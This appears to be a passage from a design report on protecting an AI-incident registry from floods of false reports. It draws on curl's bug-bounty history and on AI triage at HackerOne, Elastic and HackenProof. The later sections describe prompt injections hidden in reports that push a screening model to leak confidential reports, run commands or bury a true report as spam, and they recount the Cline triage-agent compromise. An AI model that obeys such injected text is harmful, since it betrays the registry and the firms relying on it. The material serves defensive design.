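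An attacker can spend less by filing the reports over several months. If each identity's allowance of five reports renews every month, one identity can file 25 reports in five months, so the attacker needs 400 identities and pays $20,200. The registry can prevent this by renewing the allowance only after it has resolved the earlier reports.

Making identities expensive does little to prevent a single false accusation. A rival who wants to harm supplier B needs only one identity and one report, which together cost $50.02 in the second example. A cap on reports can also block a firm's real reports if the registry counts unsigned ones towards the firm's limit. A forger could type firm A's name on five junk reports and leave A unable to report the deletion of its 412 rows, so only reports with A's signature should count towards A's limit.

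### How curl lost and regained its valid reports

The curl project has published an unusually full record of a flood of reports. These reports come from people, most of whom now use AI, and concern software flaws, so the figures are only a rough guide to what an incident registry could expect.

The curl project began paying for security reports in April 2019. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. At first about one report in six described a real flaw, according to Brockmeier's account of a talk by the lead developer. Quality began to slip in the second half of 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, when only one report in 20 or 30 was real.

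A filter for obvious AI writing would have missed most of the bad reports. In July 2025, *Death by a thousand slops* classed about 20% of that year's submissions as AI slop, meaning careless machine-written text, and about 5% as genuine vulnerabilities. The remaining three quarters were neither, though some of their senders had probably used AI and hidden it better.

The project first tried to get senders to admit using AI. From May 2025, its form included the question "Did you use an AI to find the problem or generate this submission?" (Willison, 2025). Anyone who said yes could expect follow-up questions to check that a person understood the report. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting AI use, which was predictable because they could avoid the extra work by lying. If an incident registry puts declared agents in a slower queue, they will probably stop declaring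 themselves too.

The project also banned people who submitted slop, but a banned reporter could return the next day under a new account. HackerOne, which hosted the programme, lowered a reporter's reputation score when curl closed a report as not applicable. This worried established researchers a little, but newcomers could start again with a new account. Public ridicule helped somewhat but did not stop the reports.

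The project next addressed the financial incentive. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. If a report costs 2.2 cents, as in the first example above, a $500 reward makes a guess worthwhile when it has at least a one in 23,000 chance of being right. A $10 fee would raise the break-even chance to about 2%, but the project did not want to charge one and instead ended the rewards on 31 January 2026.

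There was already some evidence that rewards were not the only cause. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties, but HackerOne's figures showed that their report volumes had stayed about the same or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg still suspected that money was a large part of the cause and left open why curl suffered more than the others.

The project moved its reports to GitHub at the same time, so the effect of ending the rewards was hard to measure. On 4 February Stenberg thought the change might not make much difference. In the *Daniel's week* email of 12 February, Stenberg reported that the volume had fallen but that slop was also arriving at the new address. Later that month, in *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the inflow had dried up substantially and wondered whether senders had not found the new form yet.

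GitHub was a poor fit for curl. It emailed the full text of each report to the team, with no way to turn this off, and it had no way to publish rejected reports or label slop for later statistics. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne without offering rewards. Stenberg's wish list for a better system included limits on how often someone may report and a minimum account age. A minimum account age would slow down a banned reporter, but an attacker can create accounts months ahead.

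The slop did not return after the move back to the old platform. By April 2026, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, the confirmed share was back to 15–16% and report volume was about double that of 2025. Starting from a share of 5%, this means that confirmed vulnerabilities rose roughly sixfold and reports that were not vulnerabilities rose by almost 80%, though more of the latter now described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

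### Why the cause of the recovery is unclear

Within a few weeks, the rewards ended, the reporting address moved twice, and the AI tools improved. The project's figures therefore cannot show the effect of each change separately.

A change in tools is the best-supported explanation. When someone asked in April what curl had done differently, Stenberg replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" (bagder, 2026). People from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, in an informal poll that he called unscientific. In *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, Ng (2026) reports that several bug bounty platforms also date the surge in AI-assisted reports to February. One of them, HackenProof, attributes the surge to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month and which could work through larger programs.

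However, better tools were available to everyone, and Google's paid programme for open source software was still receiving mostly invalid reports in September. This suggests that rewards still attracted guesses even after good tools were available, though the two programmes may also have attracted different people. A cleaner test would compare two similar projects, only one of which had stopped paying. If a registry in curl's position has time, it should change one rule at a time so that it can tell which rule to keep.

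### When most of the flood is real

The new reports overloaded the team in a different way. On one day in May 2026, curl received 18 security reports, as many as it had received over two months in 2024, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that he spent almost entire days on them. For each confirmed flaw, the team had to write a patch, find out when the bug began and publish a notice. Halfway through one release cycle, it had already confirmed a record twelve vulnerabilities, all minor or moderate.

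Bans and identity checks don't help here, because the senders are honest and mostly right. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the curl team took July off from security reports and found 22 vulnerabilities to fix in its October release. One was serious enough to bring the release forward by two weeks.

On 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had asked to join sent 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was backwards, because the suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. The confirmation rate was low partly because curl had decided to stop treating very unlikely problems as vulnerabilities.

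By then the project had changed its process again. Since 26 October it has asked people to report minor and moderate flaws publicly, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. The team accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. An incident registry could not easily do the same, because an unverified public report that B's agent deleted data would already be an accusation.

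Stenberg says the invented reports have practically disappeared since spring. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as its bounty programme produced in almost seven years. A registry that plans only for junk may therefore be unprepared for many valid reports. If agents become good at noticing incidents, the registry will need more staff or a higher threshold for what counts as an incident, and it should decide which before the queue fills up.

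### Whom each limit shuts out

Other organisations have tried different limits, and each excludes some honest senders.

| Limit | Honest senders it shuts out | How a determined flooder responds |
|---|---|---|
| A cap per sender | Anyone who finds many real problems at once | Opens more accounts |
| Closing the channel | Everyone without a private route | Waits, or has already succeeded |
| A fee per report | People who cannot pay, need to stay anonymous or gain nothing by reporting | Pays, if the damage is worth it |
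| Proof of work | Senders with slow computers | Rents fast ones |
| A minimum reputation | First-time reporters | Earns a reputation with trivial true reports |

Apple limits how many reports a researcher can have open at once. Sims, in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, which draws on the Financial Times, says a researcher who reaches the limit has to wait 30 days but can ask for a higher quota at any time. Bynario, a security team of seven, had reported eight exploits to Apple the year before, then found more than 50 in three weeks with ChatGPT. The quota system initially blocked the team when it tried to report five of them.

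One of these flaws was in macOS Screen Sharing, which lets someone view and control a Mac from another computer. A person who had logged in as a viewer could read protected files and then run commands with full control of the machine. Bynario's exploit was worth up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple has since contacted the team.

A limit on open reports also becomes stricter when the recipient is slow. If Apple takes twice as long to close a report, an honest researcher can file only half as many in a year. An incident registry with such a limit should let a sender replace a waiting report with a more urgent one. It could also raise the limit automatically for senders whose earlier reports proved true, so that a firm under attack does not have to apply for a higher one.

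In October 2026, HackerOne gave its customers more control over how many reports their public programmes receive. A cap on the whole channel protects the staff, but an attacker can use it up. If the registry accepts 200 reports a week in total, someone who files 200 forgeries on Monday morning shuts out all other senders until the next week.

Google went further in October and closed its bounty programme to all new reports of flaws in its open-source software, such as Go and Angular. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but not a reopening, according to the rules page quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google still handles earlier reports, may accept some reports through its cloud programme, and pays for improvements through its Patch Rewards Program.

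The patch programme is a sensible alternative, because software can test a patch before a person looks at it. At curl, about 200 automated checks run on each proposed code change, and Stenberg says the team need not spend time on any that fail. The programme still excludes people who can describe a flaw but not repair it. For an incident registry, the nearest equivalent would be a log entry signed by the database host, which software could also verify.

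The July closure at curl shut out everyone except customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026) announced in June, in *curl summer of bliss*, that it would apply to email as well as the form. The closure went better than the team had feared. About one report reached Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. The project received seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of them valid, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 8 August 2026. No company bought a support contract to keep its access, which Stenberg took as a sign that commercial users were not worried.

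Pausing reports for a month is riskier for an incident registry than for a program that collects software flaws. Most flaws will still be there a month later, but an agent that is deleting rows may have emptied the table by then, and the logs may be gone too. A registry that has to close its general queue should keep a small one open for incidents that are still under way.

### Fees and deposits

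Firedancer, a project of the trading firm Jump Crypto, develops software for running the Solana blockchain. Since October 2026 it has required researchers to destroy one SOL, Solana's currency, for each report they want considered for a bounty. Ng explains that they lose the SOL even if someone else has already reported the same bug.

At an illustrative price of $100 per SOL, a fee of one SOL per report would make 10,000 reports cost an attacker $1 million, however many accounts it used. The fee avoids the Sybil problem because it applies to each report, not each identity. Because the fee is destroyed, the project also earns nothing by rejecting reports. But even a careful researcher cannot know whether a report is a duplicate. If half of all valid reports are duplicates, an honest researcher would spend two SOL per bounty on average.

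Such a fee makes sense only where reporters can win a bounty. Firm A gains little by telling a registry about the deletion, so even a small charge might stop it from reporting. The engineer at B who reports under a pseudonymous key would also have to give a name to pay by card. Stenberg rejected a fee for curl because international payments and refunds would create work and the fee would deter some people with legitimate findings.

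A refundable deposit is easier on honest senders. Suppose the registry takes $10 and returns it when a report passes its checks, which let through 95% of valid reports and 20% of forgeries, as in the earlier example. An honest sender loses an average of 50 cents per report, while a forger loses $8. The registry would still have to decide whether to return deposits for quarantined reports. Keeping them would punish witnesses whose evidence someone else controls, but returning them would let forgers recover their money by inventing claims that nobody can check.

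### Proof of work

The registry can also require the sender to solve a computational puzzle. Douceur describes one in which the recipient chooses a random value y and the sender has to find x and z such that the hash of x, y and z joined together ends in n zero bits. No shortcut is known, so the sender has to try different values until some work, and each additional zero bit doubles the average work. The recipient needs only one hash to check the answer. If the registry adds the hash of the report to y, the sender cannot use one solution for several reports.

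Choosing n is difficult. With n = 32, a sender needs about 4.3 billion attempts. Suppose an honest firm's small server makes 10 million attempts a second and an attacker's graphics chip makes 10 billion. The firm needs about seven minutes to solve the puzzle for its report, while the attacker solves each puzzle in less than half a second and completes 10,000 in 72 minutes.

The registry would have to make the puzzle about 600 times harder to keep the attacker busy for a month, and the firm's server would then need three days to file one report. This is Douceur's first limit in practice, since an attacker with 1,000 times the resources gets 1,000 times the influence. A puzzle that takes a few seconds can still stop a simple script from overloading the form with thousands of reports a minute, but it won't protect the people who read the reports.

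### Reputation

Requiring a minimum reputation shuts out most of the people who report to a channel. Stenberg (2026), in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, writes that most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never reported anything to it. The share of newcomers is probably higher at an incident registry, because a firm may witness only one serious incident in several years.

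It is safer to use reputation to order the queue and set each sender's cap. A new sender might be allowed two open reports at first, and ten after three of its reports have proved true. This raises e in the formula, because the attacker must now file three true reports, as well as enrol, to get each useful identity.

An attacker could earn credit by staging incidents and reporting them truthfully. For example, it could enrol two companies it owns, have one company's agent delete rows from the other's test database, and report the deletion accurately. The database log would confirm the report. The registry should therefore give credit only for incidents that affected a party with no connection to the sender. It should also watch for accounts whose behaviour changes, since a forger can buy an account with a good record.

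How much reputation a sender loses for an inaccurate report should depend on why it was inaccurate. A sender who misread a time zone should lose fewer points than one who invented a log. If both lose the same number, honest firms will report only what they are certain about.

### Careless senders and deliberate attackers

Most of the senders who overwhelmed curl do not seem to have meant harm. Some hoped for a reward, and many believed they were helping. Careless senders may change their behavior if the registry removes the reward, explains what evidence it needs or asks a question that takes some effort to answer.

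A deliberate attacker may want to bury a true report, damage a competitor or distort a statistic. Ending a bounty would not deter such an attacker, and closing the channel may be what the attacker wants. B, for example, would benefit from a flood that made the registry stop accepting reports for three months if it expected a damaging report about its agent.

The US Federal Communications Commission faced forgery in 2017, when it asked the public whether it should repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. In *Fake Comments* (2021), the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. People and companies sent them with ordinary software, five years before language models like today's were widely available. However, the commission's public form had the same weakness as an open incident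 form.

Fake comments came from both sides. The broadband industry spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. It paid marketing firms to find supporters, and these firms submitted comments in the names of real people who had never agreed to them. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under made-up names. An unidentified person sent another 1.6 million in a similar way.

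The industry paid about 50 cents per comment, and the student paid almost nothing. Neither needed anything scarce, because the Commission's form accepted typed names without verifying them. A cap of one comment per name would not have hindered either campaign.

The two methods call for different checks. Requiring proof that an email address works would have slowed down the student, who would have needed millions of addresses. This requirement would also have made borrowing real people's names harder, but a marketing firm could have supplied its own addresses. To detect stolen names, a channel has to reach the people named through contact details it finds independently.

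The registry can contact a random sample of the named filers instead of all of them. If 10% of the names behind a set of reports are stolen, a random sample of 50 will include at least one stolen name 99.5% of the time. If the proportion of fakes were as high as in the 2017 comments, a sample of ten would almost certainly be enough. The registry should take such a sample whenever an unusual number of firms accuse the same supplier, before it publishes any total.

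It was harder to establish who was responsible for the fake comments than to show that they were fake. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay more than $4.4 million in penalties, but the Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the forgery. An operator will be able to use the same defence if it tells its agent to collect complaints about B and does not ask how the agent found them. A registry can reduce the problem by requiring operators, when they enrol, to accept responsibility for everything their agents and contractors file.

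### Keeping true reports moving during a flood

In the earlier example, 2,000 of 10,000 forged reports passed the gate. A team with 100 spare hours a week would need ten weeks to read them. If the team reads reports in order of arrival, a true report that arrives last waits the full ten weeks.

The registry can prevent this by giving each enrolled operator its own queue and reading one report from each in turn. If 40 operators have reports waiting, the team reaches A's first report within 40 reviews, or 20 hours of work, even if another operator has filed thousands. This works only if operators cannot easily enrol under many names, because each extra name gets another turn.

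Reports from people who have not enrolled have to share a queue, and the registry should reserve some time for it. Suppose the team spends 20 hours a week on this queue, enough to read 40 reports, and all 2,000 forgeries are in it. If the team picks reports at random, the engineer's report about B has a 2% chance of being read in a given week. If software can first group 1,900 of the forgeries as variations on one story and set them aside, about 100 reports remain and the chance rises to 40%.

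A clever attacker would make the forgeries resemble the true report by filing hundreds of accounts in which B's agent deletes rows at about 14:02. If the registry then set the group aside, it would set aside the engineer's report too. The registry should therefore never close a group just because its reports are similar. They all concern the same database and the same few minutes, so one look at the host's log would settle the central claim for all of them.

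## Using language models to screen reports

A language model can compare hundreds of similar reports much faster than a person can, which makes it useful when many arrive at once. Elastic, a search software company, received over 1,390 reports through its bug bounty programme in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, while the company's screening system handles one for about $2. However, the model has to read whatever a stranger sends, including text meant to mislead it.

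The systems and tests below deal with reports of software flaws, not incidents, so they are only a rough guide to what a model could do for an incident registry.

### Which tasks suit a model

| Task | What a model can add | What a fixed program does better |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | Finds "about 400 rows, just after two" in a paragraph | Checks times and totals, and confirms that a quotation appears in the report |
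| Finding duplicates | Matches two accounts in different words | Matches identical text and transaction numbers |
| Scoring plausibility | Lists evidence for and against the claim | Calculates a score from the listed values |
| Attempting a reproduction | Turns a loose description into a test | Decides whether the harm occurred |
| Closing reports | Suggests a reason | Applies the closing rule the same way every time |

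Bugcrowd uses a model to flag likely duplicate reports, which people then check. It advertises "98% confidence", but that figure doesn't show how many of the flagged reports were new.

HackerOne's *We're Running Hai Insight Agent on Our Own Bug Bounty Program* describes an indicator of how likely a report is to be valid, along with supporting and contradicting evidence from the submission. The evidence is probably more useful than the indicator, since a reviewer can check each item. Nitu argues in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* that a general-purpose model cannot reliably judge a report until someone teaches it about the product and its known false alarms. Elastic gave its model the company's past acceptance rate for each category of report, which improved accuracy more than any other change. An incident registry should be careful with such figures, because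 they could make a model too sceptical of a new kind of incident.

Models are poor at judging how serious a report is. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, asked eight models to rate 240 reports on the standard 0-to-10 severity scale. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right level for about half of them, only ten percentage points better than answering "medium" every time. Most errors were overestimates. The models treated outcomes described with "could lead to" as if they had already happened, and filled in missing details with the worst case.

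Most of these models are now old, but Claude Opus 5.5 made the same mistake in a small trial. It inferred from one report that an attacker could take over an account, which the reporter had never claimed, and gave a score of 6.1. When the researchers put the observed effects and the reporter's claims in separate fields, the score fell to 4.2. The registry's form could likewise have one box for what B's agent deleted and another for what it might have deleted.

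Some of the errors were arithmetic. A fixed formula calculates the severity score from eight choices, and two models made choices that give a score of 10.0 but reported 9.8. A program that applies the formula to the model's choices removes this kind of error.

Fixed programs are also better than language models at confirming a result. XBOW, an AI tool that searches for security flaws, topped HackerOne's US leaderboard with 285 reported vulnerabilities. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, credits fixed checks for this result and advises against trusting a language model when it reports a flaw.

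A model can still help rank the reports that no program can confirm. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) describes a test on 119 such reports, 67 of which concerned real flaws. A reviewer who followed the model's ranking would find 90% of the real flaws after 74 inspections, compared with 107 if the reports were in random order. A much cheaper conventional classifier came within about a point of the best model's F1 score, so the registry should try one before paying for a language model.

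### Automated closing at HackerOne and HackenProof

At HackerOne, an agent usually reviews a report within 5 to 15 minutes of its arrival. According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, the agent can send the report to the validation team, leave it for a human intake analyst, or act by itself. When it acts by itself, it either asks for more information or closes the report as a duplicate, spam, informative or not applicable. "Informative" means that the report is useful but needs no security fix.

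In November 2026 Lee said that agents process close to 50% of reports in this way. Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions, but gives no error rate. The bug bounty platform HackenProof said in October 2026 that it triaged 70% of submissions autonomously and aimed for 85%. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because triage can mean sorting a report as well as closing it.

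When HackerOne closes a report automatically, the researcher can get a human review by commenting, and the programme can reopen any report. This protects people who read their replies, but an agent that files a report and moves on will not object, and neither will a witness who has abandoned a pseudonymous key. A low number of objections is therefore weak evidence that the screening agent closes few valid reports.

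Elastic does not let its own model close reports, and an engineer makes the final decision. But the model receives only the reports that HackerOne's agent has passed on for validation. If HackerOne's agent wrongly closes a report, Elastic's more careful process cannot correct the mistake.

### How many true reports a model rejects

No outsider appears to have measured how often these companies' agents close valid reports. The closest independent evidence is *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' verdicts with human decisions on 9,942 published HackerOne reports. On the test set, GPT-5 rejected about 9% of the valid reports and accepted about 72% of the invalid ones.

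The model did much better when Zheng and colleagues showed it up to three similar past reports, along with reviewers' reasons for rejecting any invalid ones. On reports about leaked information, the share of invalid reports it caught rose from 29% to 86%, and it still accepted almost 90% of the valid ones.

Suppose 400 of 10,000 arriving reports are valid, as in the earlier example. At GPT-5's original rates, the registry would lose about 35 valid reports and still have to read almost 7,000 invalid ones. With examples, it would lose about 44 valid reports and read about 1,400 invalid ones. This would save a lot of reading, but 44 lost reports are too many if the model's rejections are final. Real rates could differ in either direction, because newer models are more capable and 86% of the published reports were valid, a far higher share than most open channels receive.

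A model may also copy biases in past decisions. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of these pairs, and the reporter with the lower reputation did in 25%. Wrong closures then widen the gap, because a sender loses ten reputation points when a report is closed as spam.

Elastic's model agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports. That figure may be too high, since Elastic also tuned its rules on its full history of more than 3,300 reports. The figure also combines wrong rejections with wrong acceptances. A model that rejected every report might also agree with Elastic's engineers fairly often, because they reject so many. The registry should ask any supplier of a screening model for each error rate separately.

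### Instructions hidden in a report

A sender can put a prompt injection in the description, in a comment that a web page does not display, or in an attached log, document or image. The injection might tell the model to rate the report as urgent, reveal another firm's report or run a command.

The sender may not know the instruction is there. If B's agent wrote a misleading line into the database log and A's agent attached that log as evidence, A's honest report would carry B's injection.

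*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that Cline, which makes a coding agent, set up Claude in December 2025 to sort the issues people posted on its GitHub page. Any GitHub user could post an issue, and Claude could run commands while analysing it. Claude had no permission to change Cline's code, but its workspace shared stored files with the program that published new versions. An attacker who controlled Claude could therefore tamper with those files and reach the publishing keys.

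Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act on it until Khan went public 39 days later. Cline then removed the screening agent within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong key. On 17 February somebody used the exposed key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours. That version installed an extra program, OpenClaw, but contained no malicious code. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have obtained the key, but does not trace what this attacker did.

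The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks* reports that the security firm Aikido found the risk affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Levi's *GitLost* describes a demonstration in which an outsider's public issue made GitHub's own agent leak data from private projects. In an incident registry, the equivalent would be a public report that makes the model disclose confidential ones.

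Researchers at the security company Radware and the Technion, an Israeli university, found 2,281 cases of hidden text aimed at AI in GitHub issues, comments and proposed code changes, according to HeadTopics' Japanese news article *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」*. Of these, 67% were development teams' notes to their own agents or messages coordinating agents' work. Only 43, or 2%, were attacks, most often attempts to steal credentials. Hidden text is therefore a reason to look more closely at a report, but a poor reason to reject it.

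The researchers replayed the 43 attacks on five models. Four obeyed none of them, and GPT-5.6-luna obeyed 8 (19%). GPT-5.6-luna is a small, fast model of the kind companies choose for sorting large numbers of issues. A model that resists all 43 attacks could still obey up to about 7% of similar ones, using the same 95% bound as in the audit of rejections. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

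Elastic lists its defences in detail but publishes no success rate for attacks against them. Until such figures exist, the registry should assume that some injections will work and limit their effects.

### A screening model that cannot act

Elastic's design does this fairly well. The model saves its analysis to a storage area, and a separate program posts it as an internal comment for an engineer. The model never has access to the key to Elastic's HackerOne account, so an injection cannot make it write to a researcher. Each analysis runs on a new virtual machine that shuts down after 30 minutes, and any attempt to reproduce the reported issue runs on a separate one.

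HackenProof's *AI-Powered Bug Bounty Triage* describes a tool with much wider powers. It gives an AI assistant direct access to a customer's dashboard, where the assistant can search all the reports in a programme and take actions. This is convenient, but one malicious report could then affect the others. AgentRisk's plan to let agents approve reports with no person involved had the same problem.

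Even in Elastic's design, a hijacked model could write a comment that persuades the engineer to make a bad decision. An incident registry can reduce this risk by giving the model a form instead of a blank page:

1. A fixed program checks the signature, fields and totals, and converts attachments to plain text.
2. The model receives one report at a time, with no credentials, tools, internet access or memory of other reports.
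3. It fills in a form that accepts only numbers, times and choices from a list.
4. A separate program discards any other output and applies rules that the registry wrote in advance. It can add a label, choose a queue, send a private alert or ask the sender a prewritten question.
5. A person decides on public accusations and shutdowns, and reads a random sample of the reports that the model recommended rejecting.

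The registry's staff can test this design by assuming that an attacker chooses every value on the model's form and working out the worst result. The design is probably safe enough if that result is an unnecessary private alert, but the rules need to change if it is a closed report that nobody will look at again.

A model that checks for duplicates is harder to isolate because it has to see other reports. A fixed program could pick likely matches, show the model one pair at a time, and let it answer only "same", "different" or "unsure". The registry should not tell the sender about a match with a confidential report. Otherwise, a company could submit guesses about a competitor to learn what others had reported.

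The cheap checks should come first, because a flood of reports also increases the registry's bill for the model. Elastic pays $0.50 to $1.15 to analyse a report. At that price, screening 10,000 forgeries would cost the registry $5,000 to $11,500, while the attacker in the earlier example paid $200 to write them.

### Screening the deletion report

The report from A's agent arrives at 14:10 UTC. The fixed program verifies A's signature and confirms that 96,310 minus 95,898 is 412. The model then reads the description, which says that B's agent deleted 412 rows and could have wiped the whole table, and fills in its form:

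```
event claimed:         data deletion
rows claimed lost:     412
basis for the claim:   log extract
wider harm:            possible, not reported
text addressed to AI:  no
missing evidence:      database host's log
plausibility:          medium
suggested route:       private alert
```

The separate program confirms that 412 matches the number A's agent entered in the original report. Since A has enrolled and the signature is valid, the rules allow a private alert to both firms. A staff member asks the database host for its log, and the registry publishes nothing about B until that person has seen it.

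If a hijacker adds an instruction to shut down B's agent and the model follows it, the separate program discards the form and sends the report to a person, because "shut down" is not on the list of routes. If the instruction is to send a private alert instead, it may succeed, and each firm would lose about an hour.

An injection that hides a true report is more dangerous. Suppose the log contains a line from B's agent instructing the model to treat the report as spam. If the model complies and staff check 5% of recommended rejections, there is a 95% chance that nobody reads the report. The rules should therefore send every signed data-loss report from an enrolled firm to a person, whatever the model recommends.

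### When the reporter and the screener run the same model

Agents that run on the same model may misread the same log, and a screener that runs on that model may then miss the mistake. Suppose the model misreads one log in 50. If the reporting agent and the registry's screener made mistakes independently, both would misread the same log once in 2,500 cases. If they always misread the same logs, both would be wrong once in 50 cases.

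A second reading by the same model can catch some errors. Elastic has a separate Claude reviewer score each report before it sees the first analysis, so it does not repeat the earlier score. In tests, this reviewer caught problems such as inflated severity in roughly 15% of cases. It is less likely to catch a misunderstanding that both copies of Claude share.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* argues that an independent review needs a different model, method or person. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, doubts that adding models brings much variety when their training data is similar. Both are opinions, and HackerOne makes money from human researchers. But Feng and colleagues cite an evaluation of six model families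 on more than 31,000 software flaws. Different models tended to make the same errors, apparently because the descriptions were vague. The risk of shared errors is another reason for the registry to check the host's log.

Forgers can also test their drafts on popular screening models, just as they can run the registry's published checks.

The registry usually won't know which model a sender used, so it can't screen each report with a different one. When it plants false reports to test its gates, it can have several models write them, including the screening model. If the screening model's forgeries pass more often than the other models' forgeries, the registry should switch to another screening model or have people read more of the reports that the current one accepts.
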